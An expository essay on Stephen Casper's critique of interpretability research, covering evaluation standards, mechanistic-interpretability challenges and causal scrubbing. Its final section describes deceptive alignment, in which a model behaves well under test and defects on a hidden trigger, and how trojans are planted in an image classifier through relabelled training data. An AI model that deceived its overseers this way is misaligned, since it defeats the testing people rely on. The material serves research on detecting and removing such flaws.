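# Stephen Casper's case for judging interpretability research by its practical usefulness

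## The standard: an interpretation is good if it is useful

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. These models are mostly neural networks, which are made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. An image classifier starts from the brightness of each pixel and ends, many layers later, with a score for each label it can assign. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and no programmer decides what any one neuron is for. Someone who has the model can therefore read every weight and activation and still not know why it labelled a photograph "dog".

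Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation into steps a person can understand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares this to working out what a compiled program does from its binary file, with the network's weights in place of the binary. Much of the work is looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that researchers claim carries out one identifiable task. They usually support the claim by disabling or altering those parts and watching how the outputs change.

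A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to re-express another model's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each item will match one recognisable concept, since single neurons often activate for several unrelated things. A trojan is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in a photograph. Attackers could use trojans to sabotage a model, and researchers plant them to test their tools on a known flaw.

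Stephen Casper wrote the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence while he was a PhD student at MIT, working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In an interview about the sequence on the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that he usually describes himself as working on interpretability and adversaries, which are inputs built to make a model fail. He criticises the field as someone who works in it, and in 2025 he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

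Casper's series of twelve posts grew out of *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022), a survey he co-wrote that covered more than 300 works on the inner structures of deep networks. He listed the survey as a prequel to the series but stressed that the opinions in the posts were his alone. He took several premises from the survey, including that practitioners seldom use interpretability tools and that papers often cherry-pick, showing the examples on which a method looks best and leaving out typical ones.

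Casper published the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, on 9 February 2023 under the forum name scasper. Its thesis is that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". Casper admitted that he had worded this as bait. He based it on the observation that engineers were using very little of what interpretability papers proposed, even though someone had by then compiled a database of 5,199 such papers. Casper regards AI safety as an engineering problem at its core, so he thinks that tools meant to help align powerful systems should already be helping with real systems.

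Casper believes the world needs such tools. Developers mostly judge a model by its score on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training, and he points out that any evaluation short of deployment is only a proxy for how the model will perform. If the training and test data share a bias, a model that has absorbed it will score well, and developers who select for high scores will also select for the bias. Trojans are harder to catch because nobody's test set contains the trigger. In the interview with Filan, he said the main theoretical attraction of interpretability is that it might characterise what a model will do on very unusual inputs, where treating the model as a black box is unlikely to find anything.

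### Grading hard and easy methods alike

In 2015 a Google image classifier labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper's second post tells a parable based on the incident, in which two researchers try to fix such a model. Alice, a very skilled mechanistic researcher, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and bodies, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is slightly wrong, and the edited model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data and notices that it includes few Black people. He suggests retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

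Casper thinks all classes of solution should be judged by the same standard. Alice's work was harder and would make the better paper, but neither fact counts in its favor if the goal was to repair the classifier. He also came to think that the definition of "interpretability" matters little to an engineer, although a draft of the post had defined an interpretability tool as any method for better predicting or describing something novel about a system. He regards a test score, a gap someone has spotted in the dataset, an input that makes the model fail and a circuit diagram as the same sort of thing, and thinks a researcher should use whichever solves the problem.

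The parable is an illustration, and Casper chose how it ends. Google's actual fix was cruder than either repair in the story. A commenter noted that, at least as of 2018, the company had stopped the system from labelling anything as a gorilla. Bob also knows to look for missing faces only because users have already complained. He would have no such hint with a trojan or a model that behaves well only under observation. Casper grants that mechanistic tools look well suited to such cases, but he answers that AI can do immense harm without deception, and that there are alternatives to mechanistic methods even where deception is the worry. These limits don't undermine the rule, since it requires only that Alice and Bob face the same test, whoever wins.

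### The dog neuron

In the third post, Casper discusses how to test an interpretation. A researcher who explains part of a network usually has no independent record of what that part does, and so cannot check the explanation directly. Casper proposes an engineer's standard, by which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. He then sorts the ways researchers defend their interpretations into three kinds and applies each to the same example.

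A researcher might use a tool to generate an image that activates one chosen neuron as strongly as possible, see that the image looks like dogs, and announce that she has found a dog neuron. She would be relying on intuition, and Casper objects that this treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. He also worries that if researchers reward explanations that feel right, they will end up with methods that do well on simple mechanisms and in hand-picked cases. This follows from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. One evaluation framework he cites makes intuitive appeal an official standard, with a criterion called "persuadability".

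Next she runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron activates more consistently for dogs than for other things. She now has a measurement, and she has tested a prediction that could have failed. Casper still classes this as weak, ad hoc evaluation, because she has not used the interpretation for anything, and a neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something more complicated. He sees the same weakness when researchers report a proxy measure with no link to any practical use, or score a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. Each paper also tends to use its own measure, which lets researchers choose one that makes their method look good. He includes an earlier paper of his own, on clusters of neurons, in this criticism.

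Finally, she removes the neuron. The network stops classifying dogs correctly but performs as before on everything else, and the same pattern holds for dog pictures unlike those it was trained on. Casper is satisfied only at this point, because the interpretation let her make a precise change to the model and predict its effects.

Real neurons have proved harder to interpret. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023 between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues, includes a debate about a neuron that activates on French text. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that it should be called a "French neuron", since it might be doing something inexplicable that just happens to come up in French. Greenblatt added that a model may contain many such neurons, and that they can't all be doing the same thing.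 Nanda, who had worked on the neuron, agreed that there were several and that some mattered far more than others. The example shows how far Casper's weak evidence can be from a finding one could act on.

He accepts three kinds of task as meaningful tests:

- predicting how a model will handle inputs unlike its training data, for example by designing inputs that break it or by discovering a trojan;
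- controlling the model through guided edits, for example by removing a trojan or cleanly implanting one;
- abandoning a model that does something nontrivial, or a part of it, and putting a simpler reverse-engineered system in its place, such as a decision tree or a short program.

Casper says that these cover every case because a person can work with a model's inputs, work on the model itself, or get rid of it and use something else. This is a plausible list of what one can do with a model, but it omits some reasons for wanting an explanation. Casper himself mentioned to Filan that interpretability tools could help determine legal accountability, and a court that wants to know why a model refused someone a loan may not want to predict, edit or replace it. He did not think such uses would matter much for safety, which is probably why he left them off his list.

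When Casper wrote, he thought meaningful benchmarks in interpretability were almost nonexistent, and he and several coauthors had just built one that measured whether tools helped people rediscover planted trojans. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) have since improved the situation with *MIB*, a shared benchmark with two tracks, four tasks and five models. They favour methods that precisely and concisely recover the relevant causal pathways in a network. A shared benchmark addresses Casper's complaint that researchers devise their own measures of success. It is less clear that it meets his full standard, because researchers who recover a pathway must still show that it helps with one of his three tasks.

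### Four papers from one conference

Casper wanted evidence that the field evaluates its work badly. Hand-picking weak papers would not have shown this, so he took all four papers with "interpretability" in the title that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, accepted in 2021.

Of the four papers Casper examined, one traced which training examples most influence a type of image-generating network. Its checks included confirming that examples influence themselves, which Casper calls trivial. Another introduced a logical language for describing models, but its only experiments measured how long it took to check statements on decision trees. In the third, Pan and colleagues sped up a vision model by discarding redundant patches of the image, then described the resulting maps of important regions as "obviously" better than those of rival methods. Casper looked at the maps and did not find this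 obvious at all. In the fourth, Ismail and colleagues trained networks to produce cleaner maps of the pixels that matter. They tested the result on a quantity close to the one they had trained for, and compared it with a random baseline but no comparable earlier method. Casper concluded that none of the four papers had connected its method to anything of practical value, though he allowed that they might be good in other respects.

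The selection rule protects Casper from the charge of cherry-picking but does little else. Even if half of all interpretability papers met his standard, four chosen at random would all fail it about one time in sixteen. The rule also misses papers that have "explanation" or "circuit" in their titles instead. It selected one paper that was not about neural networks and another that was mainly about speed, and Casper alone judged whether the papers met his standard. His general claim rests much more on the survey of 300 works and on the other critics he cites, several of whom had been calling for better evaluation since the 2010s.

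### Whether usefulness is too early a test

Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood, made the point in a comment under Casper's first post that a young science may produce nothing practical for years and still be on the right track. He gave three reasons why useful tools might not exist yet. Researchers might have a clear and well-argued plan that still lacks some components, they might have only a rough idea that this sort of work has to help eventually, or they might be doing it for the interest, the status or the salary. Only a clear plan would reassure him, since it also lets outsiders see whether the research is on course. He thought the rough idea was very common among people motivated by extreme risks and could lead them to misdirect their effort, although he was not sure it was a bad bet overall.

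Casper replied that he knew of no worked-out example of such a plan. Nanda and Greenblatt suggested only two, though the field had published thousands of papers. Nanda said that the interpretability team at Anthropic was concentrating on superposition because nobody could properly study circuits in language models without dealing with it first. Superposition is the apparent tendency of networks to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Greenblatt thought that the Alignment Research Center, another safety organisation, also had such a plan, but conceded that it had not published enough for him to point to.

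The argument resumed in August 2023, when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long essay on the same forums against nearly every argument for interpretability as a route to AI safety, including twenty that Nanda had collected. He argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. For instance, researchers had noticed sudden jumps in a model's ability during training by measuring its behaviour, and looked inside the model only afterwards. Segerie was equally critical of papers that Casper had presented as successes. One group had found and removed neurons responsible for bias in an image model, and Segerie asked what would have happened if they had just added pictures of Black women to the training data. Bob makes the same kind of repair in the parable, so Segerie was applying Casper's own standard, but more strictly than Casper had.

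Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical value. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. Segerie replied that the same argument could justify any line of research. He has a point, because electricity and astronomy come to mind as examples only because they succeeded. Ngo did offer a way to identify promising fields, which was to look for deep problems with striking phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. He also agreed, based on Segerie's figures on junior researchers, that people were probably overemphasizing interpretability. Segerie has since moved some way towards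 Ngo's view. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that progress looked more feasible, mainly because of SAEs and related techniques.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who answers the field's skeptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more generally wary of dismissing whole areas of research. He has seen language generation go from a niche topic to one that practically defines AI, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to the most popular subject, seemingly overnight, in 2022. He therefore prefers to judge claims one at a time.

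Casper allows more room for basic science than his slogan suggests. The first post describes purely exploratory work as good and necessary, and he told Filan that he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks are useless. But he thought most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a more even balance with practical work. If very capable systems might arrive soon, he thought, more people should be working on tools to evaluate them. He also argued that researchers can use practical tests to see whether they are making progress, even if the signal is muddled, whereas they can explore for a long time before learning whether it was worthwhile. He was skeptical that basic science would eventually pay off, because people were saying much the same things in 2017 and he had seen no remarkable progress of that kind since. He repeated this complaint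 to Ngo in the comments on Segerie's essay, but added that it was unlikely to change Ngo's mind, since Ngo probably expected slow returns anyway.

Casper never said what the right proportions would be, and "most of the field" was his impression rather than a count. His remark about feedback is the stronger part of the answer because it answers Ngo on his own terms.

By the time of the December 2023 dialogue, the two sides agreed about how useful mechanistic interpretability was so far. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, basically accepted that it was not yet useful for anything people might want to do with a model outside interpretability itself. Shlegeris wanted a research approach to have either some empirical grounding or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful, and he worried about work that had neither. An approach could most easily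 get that grounding, in his view, by being useful for a task and getting better at it over time. Greenblatt was willing to support mechanistic work for a while even if it could not yet compete with other methods, much as a government supports an infant industry, provided that somebody eventually compared it with them.

They disagreed about how much understanding would be enough. A common way to score an explanation of one component is to compare the model's loss, or average prediction error, under three conditions. The intact model has a loss of M. Replacing the component's output with its average value removes the component's contribution and raises the loss to A. Replacing the component with code that does only what the explanation says gives a loss of E. The share explained is (A − E) / (A − M), so a perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that does no better than the average value scores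 zero. This is in effect Casper's replacement task with a graded score.

The scores were modest. Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave 10 to 20% to the best-known finding in the field, which concerns "induction heads", components that continue a pattern the text has already shown. Nanda's best example was a component of the small language model GPT-2 Small that suppresses repetition of earlier words. The explanation of it scored 77%, and a more specific explanation scored 30 to 40%. Greenblatt thought explanations should score about 99%. He roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and so might leave out everything that made GPT-4 a safety concern. Nanda called this a compelling point, but he suspected that the differences that matter for safety are in a few crucial places, which researchers could study without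 explaining the whole model. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%.

When Oliver Habryka, the fourth participant, suggested watching for neurons associated with deception, Greenblatt replied that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept from the model's activations, would work better. Nanda agreed that this was the obvious first thing to try. In a July 2025 interview, he told Rob Wiblin that he had once seen a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in mechanistic interpretability but now saw a "high chance of medium big deal", as one useful tool among many. His team later changed course, as he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

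## What Casper found wrong with mechanistic interpretability, and the challenge he set it

In the sixth post of the series, Casper turned from interpretability in general to the mechanistic branch, which dominates the field within AI safety. He reviewed a handful of its best-known papers, most of them from or inspired by the online journal Distill. He called this research valuable and foundational to his own thinking, but he thought each paper had at least one of four faults: hand-picked results, toy tasks, dependence on expert labour, and a lack of tools that an engineer would choose over the alternatives.

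### Cats, foxes and car hoods

The picture that suggested a dog neuron was a feature visualization, an image made to activate one neuron strongly. Olah and colleagues published an influential article on the technique in 2017, with a cover showing striking images that are easy to describe. Casper, who often worked with feature visualizations, asked readers to compare the cover with random examples from a deep layer of another image network. The random examples were much murkier, and he said they were typical.

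Casper objected to arguments that consisted of one chosen example after another, though he didn't mind a paper opening with its best pictures and admitted to doing this himself. In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues used generated images to interpret a single neuron as responding to cats, foxes and car hoods, though Casper thought the hoods looked more like pool tables. They supported their interpretation with real photographs that activated the neuron strongly, and Casper asked why one shouldn't just use the photographs. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict how neurons would respond, and people did better with photographs than with generated images.

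A commenter replied that the 2017 article had already answered this. It shows neurons that activate on similar photographs, then uses generated images to show which aspects of those photographs each neuron responds to. Dog photographs alone, for example, can't show whether a neuron responds to snouts or to fur. Casper accepted that visualizations can add something to photographs, and said he had never heard anyone claim that they were simply better. He still wished the article had tested them on a task.

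He made a related complaint about a 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues. A large network has an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so a researcher who examines enough of them will find some that seem to make sense. The paper presented a few without correcting for how many its authors could have examined.

### Tasks that a person could program

Casper thought mechanistic researchers consistently picked problems that were too easy. Cammarata and colleagues studied how an image network detects curves, and found that it builds edges from pixels and curves from edges, as one would expect. Induction heads, which continue patterns in a text, do a job that a two-state machine could do. Nanda and colleagues explained a small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

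His most detailed example concerns GPT-2 Small, which was not a toy model. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone, where the model should predict "Mary". They concluded that the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the procedure gives "Alice", but GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Charlie". Wang and colleagues had therefore explained only how the model handles one restricted set of sentences.

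The researchers did not say in any of the papers how they had chosen their tasks. Casper worried that they might have tried several and reported whichever worked, and he asked them to describe in future how they chose. The field has since made some progress on disclosing and varying its choice of tasks. Its shared benchmark from 2025 includes two tasks that its designers chose because nobody had studied them extensively, along with two well-studied ones.

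Casper's deeper objection was that toy tasks remove the hard part of explaining a network, which is coming up with a hypothesis about its mechanism before testing it. The hypothesis is easy to guess on a toy task because a person could write a program for the task, but in that case nobody needs a neural network to do it. A commenter answered that there are many cases in science where toy problems led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper did not dispute this, but replied that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend towards this after six years of research on circuits.

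### Who comes up with the hypotheses

In the work Casper reviewed, experts came up with the hypotheses by hand, which takes too much effort to repeat for every mechanism in a large model. He concluded that automating this process was the only hope of scaling up, and even the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritize. One commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, given how useful human thought is. They proposed combining human and machine labour so that the human labour needed grows very slowly with the size of the network, perhaps with its logarithm, or not at all. This is a better target because it allows a method in which an expert spends a week on any model, however large.

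Casper told Filan in 2023 that generative and coding models were making it possible to automate much more of interpretability. This has largely come true. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and produce findings that researchers can test by intervening. Models such as Claude and Gemini already carry out interpretability research on request. Tan thinks the bottleneck moved during 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results, and is building a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be rerun and whether its findings generalize. Expert labour did limit the field when Casper wrote, but it was not the permanent limit he feared. Working out whether a hypothesis is right has become a more pressing problem,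 because agents can produce so many.

### No tools that compete

Casper's remaining complaint was that mechanistic work had not given engineers competitive tools for real problems, despite all the attention it received in AI safety. He thought researchers still judged success by intuition too often. For example, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that a network they had trained was more interpretable because people could more easily think of hypotheses about its neurons.

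He also warned against reading much into a subnetwork that performs a task. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting the connections that hurt performance from a network with random weights can leave a subnetwork that does the task. Researchers who strip a trained network down to the parts that matter for a task may likewise have compressed it without finding a mechanism. When a commenter asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalize, Casper conceded that it might, but argued that a part that does something in isolation may not do the same thing inside the whole network.

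He also gave credit to the papers on curve detection and modular addition, which he thought were thorough enough to leave little doubt about how those networks worked. He praised Wang and colleagues for their careful tests, in which disabling the circuit hurt performance on the task, and said they came closest to competitive work. He wanted them to then use what they had found, for instance to debug a model or plant a backdoor in it. Google DeepMind's mechanistic team later moved some way in his direction, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards work it can measure on proxy tasks.

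### Old fields under new names

In the fifth post, Casper accused the AI safety community of isolation. He had often heard its members tell junior researchers to dive into projects rather than read much. He thought this had led the community to rename and partly repeat work that others had already done. In the survey he co-wrote, only one of 21 subsections covered circuits, and only four drew significantly on work from the safety community.

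His main example was superposition, the spreading of concepts over many neurons. Bengio and colleagues had described "entanglement" among neurons in 2012, and a large literature on how to disentangle them followed. Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a language model represents a word with several meanings. Olah and colleagues barely engaged with the disentanglement literature in 2017 and 2020, although Casper found that a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues covered it much more thoroughly. He also argued that forming a mechanistic hypothesis is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification or examples. Textbooks in that field explain how hard the problem is.

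The commenters were divided. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the second case, because it was possible but not obvious that mechanistic work needs program synthesis. Another pointed out that Olah and Nanda had both written about the similarity to reverse-engineering compiled software, and that Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy without taking any methods from it. The same commenter did not think it was necessarily bad for two groups to study one topic under different names. Casper answered that the two vocabularies had confused him, and that the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for training more interpretable networks while the safety community had not. The commenter still disagreed, because they thought starting from scratch can help a field. They wanted a specific result that someone had wrongly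 presented as new, or a real example of needless confusion.

A third commenter, who did not work on interpretability, gave an example that supported Casper. Geiger, Icard and Potts had spent several years on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model counts as a faithful summary of a complicated one. It looked closely related to causal scrubbing, which safety researchers published in 2022 as a way of testing mechanistic hypotheses, but the commenter saw little sign that those researchers had engaged with causal abstraction.

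The charge of isolation seems fair for the early papers, but interpretability and disentanglement research differ in their aims. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) draws on the disentanglement literature to study how far changing one concept inside a model disturbs others. It also notes that disentanglement researchers try to learn a good representation from scratch, whereas interpretability researchers start with an existing large network and look for a simplified causal model of it. Methods for the first task may not work for the second.

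### The image network

In his seventh post, Casper challenged mechanistic researchers to work out two labelling rules that he had made up and kept secret, by studying small networks he had trained on each rule. The tasks were still toy problems, but as far as he knew, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a network on a task that the researchers had not chosen themselves. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charity donations. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both parts in 2023, the second with a reservation, sooner than Casper had expected. They spent about 24 working hours on each part, and Heimersheim spent a few more days testing.

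The first network sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, into two classes with 95.58% accuracy on test images. Casper kept the labelling rule secret, but said that it fitted into one sentence and supplied a picture of a handwritten "1" as a clue. The rule adds up the differences in brightness between an image and the clue at every pixel, ignoring their signs. Images with a small or a large total get the label 1, and those in between get 0.

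Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the last layer before the output, which has 200 neurons. They plotted its activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the arms. They then generated feature visualizations for all the neurons, some of which showed a "1" and others its photographic negative. The clue image lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other. The network had 48 detectors for the "1" and 31 "anti-detectors" for the negative, while the other 121 neurons did nothing useful. If either group activated strongly enough, the network labelled the image 1.

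They scored each image by subtracting 0.5 from each clue pixel, multiplying the result by the matching image pixel, and adding up the products. This is nearly equivalent to Casper's rule. For an image pixel *a* and a clue pixel *b* that is either 0 or 1, |*a* − *b*| = *b* − 2*a*(*b* − 0.5), so a higher score means a smaller distance. The equivalence is inexact only because some of the clue's pixels are grey. With suitable cut-offs, labels based on the score matched the network's for 96.2% of images.

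They tested the mechanism in two ways. First they held one group of neurons at its lowest activation. With the anti-detectors suppressed, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative, and with the detectors suppressed, it did no better than chance on images resembling the "1". Each change had little effect on the other kind of image.

The second test was causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain differences between inputs don't matter to certain parts of the network. The researcher therefore replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the outputs should barely change. Here the useless neurons could take their activations from any image. A detector that should be inactive took its activation from another image on which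 it should be inactive, and one that should be active took it from an image with a similar score. With all these replacements made at once, the network gave 93 to 94% of images the same label as before. Guessing would preserve about half of the labels, so the hypothesis leaves roughly an eighth of the network's above-chance performance unexplained.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Feature visualization also did well, and the solvers listed it among their most useful tools for this network. They looked at the visualizations of every neuron and then tested the ideas they got from them, so his complaint about cherry-picking does not apply. The clue weakens the result somewhat, because another participant used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside. Casper regretted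 giving the clue, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have managed without it. By the standard of his gorilla parable, the mechanistic method explained how the network worked but had no clear advantage in finding the rule.

### The transformer

The second network was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly. His secret program keeps a running total that starts at zero:

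1. If *x*² is less than 200√*y*, add 3.
2. If *y*² is less than 600√*x*, subtract 2.
3. Compute *x* to the power 1.5, drop any fraction and divide by 8. Add the remainder, then subtract 5.
4. If *x* + *y* is less than 133 and the total is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if the total is negative, and 1 otherwise.

If *x* = 16 and *y* = 40, the first step raises the total to 3, because 256 is less than about 1,265. The second lowers it to 1, because 1,600 is less than 2,400. The third lowers it to −4, because 16 to the power 1.5 is 64, which is divisible by 8. Both conditions of the fourth step hold, so it raises the total to 1.5, and the answer is 1. If *y* is 49 instead, the second step doesn't apply, because 2,401 is more than 2,400. The total after the third step is then −2, which is too high for the fourth step to apply, so the answer is 0.

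Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this program in the network. A transformer uses attention to move information between input positions, with weights that depend on the input. When they fixed these weights at their averages, the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs, so they studied this simpler version. In it, each value of *x* and each value of *y* adds a stored amount to each of two scores, and the answer is 1 when both scores pass a threshold. This rule matched the simplified network on 97.9% of pairs and the original on 91.5%. Under causal scrubbing, the original network's accuracy on all pairs fell from 98.6% to 94.1%.

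The solvers concluded that the network had mostly memorized its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the others from their neighbours. It had never learned the squares, roots and remainders, so nobody could read them off its weights. The solvers did not consider this a failure, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and doubted that the original program would help anyone predict it better. Although Casper had asked for the program, he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because showing that the program was out of reach was illuminating. He still wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between 0s and 1s, when it had learned the irregular stripes from the third step so well.

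Later in 2023, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* offered a different explanation of the same network. In a grid of the answers with a row for each *x*, every row is all 0s, is all 1s, or switches between them once or twice. Row 16, for example, starts with 0s, changes to 1s at *y* = 2 and returns to 0s at *y* = 49. The analyst argued that the network learns which pattern each row follows and roughly where it switches. Some neurons push the left or right part of a row towards 0, and others push the right part or the whole row towards 1. Four of the 1,024 neurons in the relevant layer reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers when the rest were disabled. The analyst had picked these four deliberately, so the result is open to Casper's objection about cherry-picking, but the analyst then sorted all the strongly active neurons in the layer into five similar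 families.

The analysis also corrected the first solution, in which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to find only noise in attention. The network has eight attention heads, each of which moves information separately. Letting two of them vary while the other six stayed fixed at their averages raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 98.9%. The analyst thought these two heads mainly carried information about *y*. After the attention step, a simple classifier could recover *x* every time but *y* only 78% of the time. This would help explain the errors that puzzled Casper. The third step of his program depends only on *x*, which the network represents clearly, but the network also needs the exact value of *y* to place a curved boundary correctly.

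The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A network that stores a pattern and some approximate switching points for each row has not learned Casper's program, so the solvers' main claim stands. In a comment, the analyst suggested that the network might follow a coherent procedure for the rows and interpolate to find the switching points. More troubling, the first account passed causal scrubbing even though it missed what two of the heads were doing. The analyst remarked that if the new explanation was right and the old one wrong, the test had failed as a check. As an alternative check, the analyst set a transformer's weights by hand so that it followed a similar procedure, and it matched Casper's program perfectly. The analyst acknowledged that this proves a transformer can work that way, but not that Casper's did. Casper replied that the solution was impressive and that the differences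 between the two projects made an interesting case study.

### How far two toy networks can go

The transformer led Casper to think that cherry-picked studies had encouraged the idea that networks learn neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate instead, he reasoned, researchers should not look for programs inside them and should expect little from attempts to explain realistic models thoroughly. He also became less hopeful that people could learn new facts about a subject by studying a model trained on it, because an excellent account of this transformer had not revealed the rule behind its data.

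Two networks are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and these two gave opposite results. The image network found a tidy solution, though nobody had picked its task for that purpose. The network trained on modular addition, whose code Casper had reused for his transformer, also found a tidy solution. His second rule combined square roots, remainders and arbitrary constants, and about half of every row was in the training data, so a network could do very well by filling in the gaps. Casper also cited theoretical work and the field's general difficulties to support his view. The transformer shows only that a network can be highly accurate without learning the rule behind its labels, and that researchers can discover this by looking inside. That is useful to know about a model, even for researchers who hoped to find a program in it.

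Casper wanted future challenges to avoid toy problems entirely, and planned a contest on finding trojans in a larger image model. A commenter thought this went too far, because toy problems take few resources to work on, isolate one difficulty at a time and let people try out immature methods. With the second network, for example, an independent researcher with a laptop re-examined a published solution and found what it had missed in about a month of focused work.

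## Tests with planted flaws, from image trojans to hidden objectives

Casper saw trojans as a way to study deception. *EIS VIII*, the eighth post in his series, starts from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has an objective that its developers did not intend, and it behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective. In an example Paul Christiano gave the same year, a model might behave well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of an enormous number. Its developers can't work out the solution, so they can't include it in a test, and the model passes every test they run.

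Casper argues that a model's reasons for deceiving matter to people deciding how to build it, but much less to an engineer who must debug it once it exists. For that engineer, a deceptive model is like one with a trojan. Both misbehave on a trigger that is hard to find during development, and both probably use a substantial part of the network to do so.

Casper himself noted that people plant trojans, usually by tampering with training data, whereas deception would arise on its own. Charlie Steiner raised several more differences in the comments on *EIS VIII*, and Casper accepted most of them. A deceptive model might have no single trigger, and might be helpful or harmful from moment to moment depending on what best manages the people around it, a point Casper added to the post. Some trojan detectors look for features with unusual statistics, which won't help if deception comes from the model's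 normal reasoning. Steiner also noted that someone looking for a trojan in a classifier can start from the wrong label it produces, while nobody knows in advance what a deceptive model will do. Casper said this might be the most important part of the problem, but that diagnostic tools were not meant to solve it.

Casper's proposed remedy was latent adversarial training, which might remove a flaw that nobody has found. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for small changes to an input that make the model fail, and train it to behave well despite them. Latent adversarial training instead changes the activations partway through the network. If *f* is the early part of the network and *g* is the rest, the ordinary method trains on the small change δ that does the most damage to *g*(*f*(*x* + δ)), and the latent method trains on the δ that does the most damage to *g*(*f*(*x*) +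 δ). Developers can't show Christiano's model the factors that would trigger its flaw, but they may be able to push its activations into the state that the factors would cause. Casper called these altered activations "synthetic hallucinations". He told Filan that only this method and mechanistic interpretability were specially suited to problems like deception.

Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). The method made image and language models more robust to trojans and new kinds of attack, even though the training included no examples that triggered them. But in some cases, training for robustness made a model more vulnerable to failures it had not been trained on, so developers who remove a flaw without seeing it still need a way to check that it is gone. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation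 of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the changes at a particular harmful behaviour. This brings back Steiner's difficulty, because developers must know which behaviour to aim at.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They used three kinds of trigger, with four trojans of each:

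- A patch is a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for instance, makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- A style changes the look of the whole photograph. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler".
- A natural feature is an object that was in the photograph already. Any picture containing a fork becomes a "cicada".

To plant a patch or style trojan, the researchers altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. To plant a natural-feature trojan, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering them. The patch and style trojans worked on 82 to 100% of test images, and the natural-feature trojans on 31 to 43%. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

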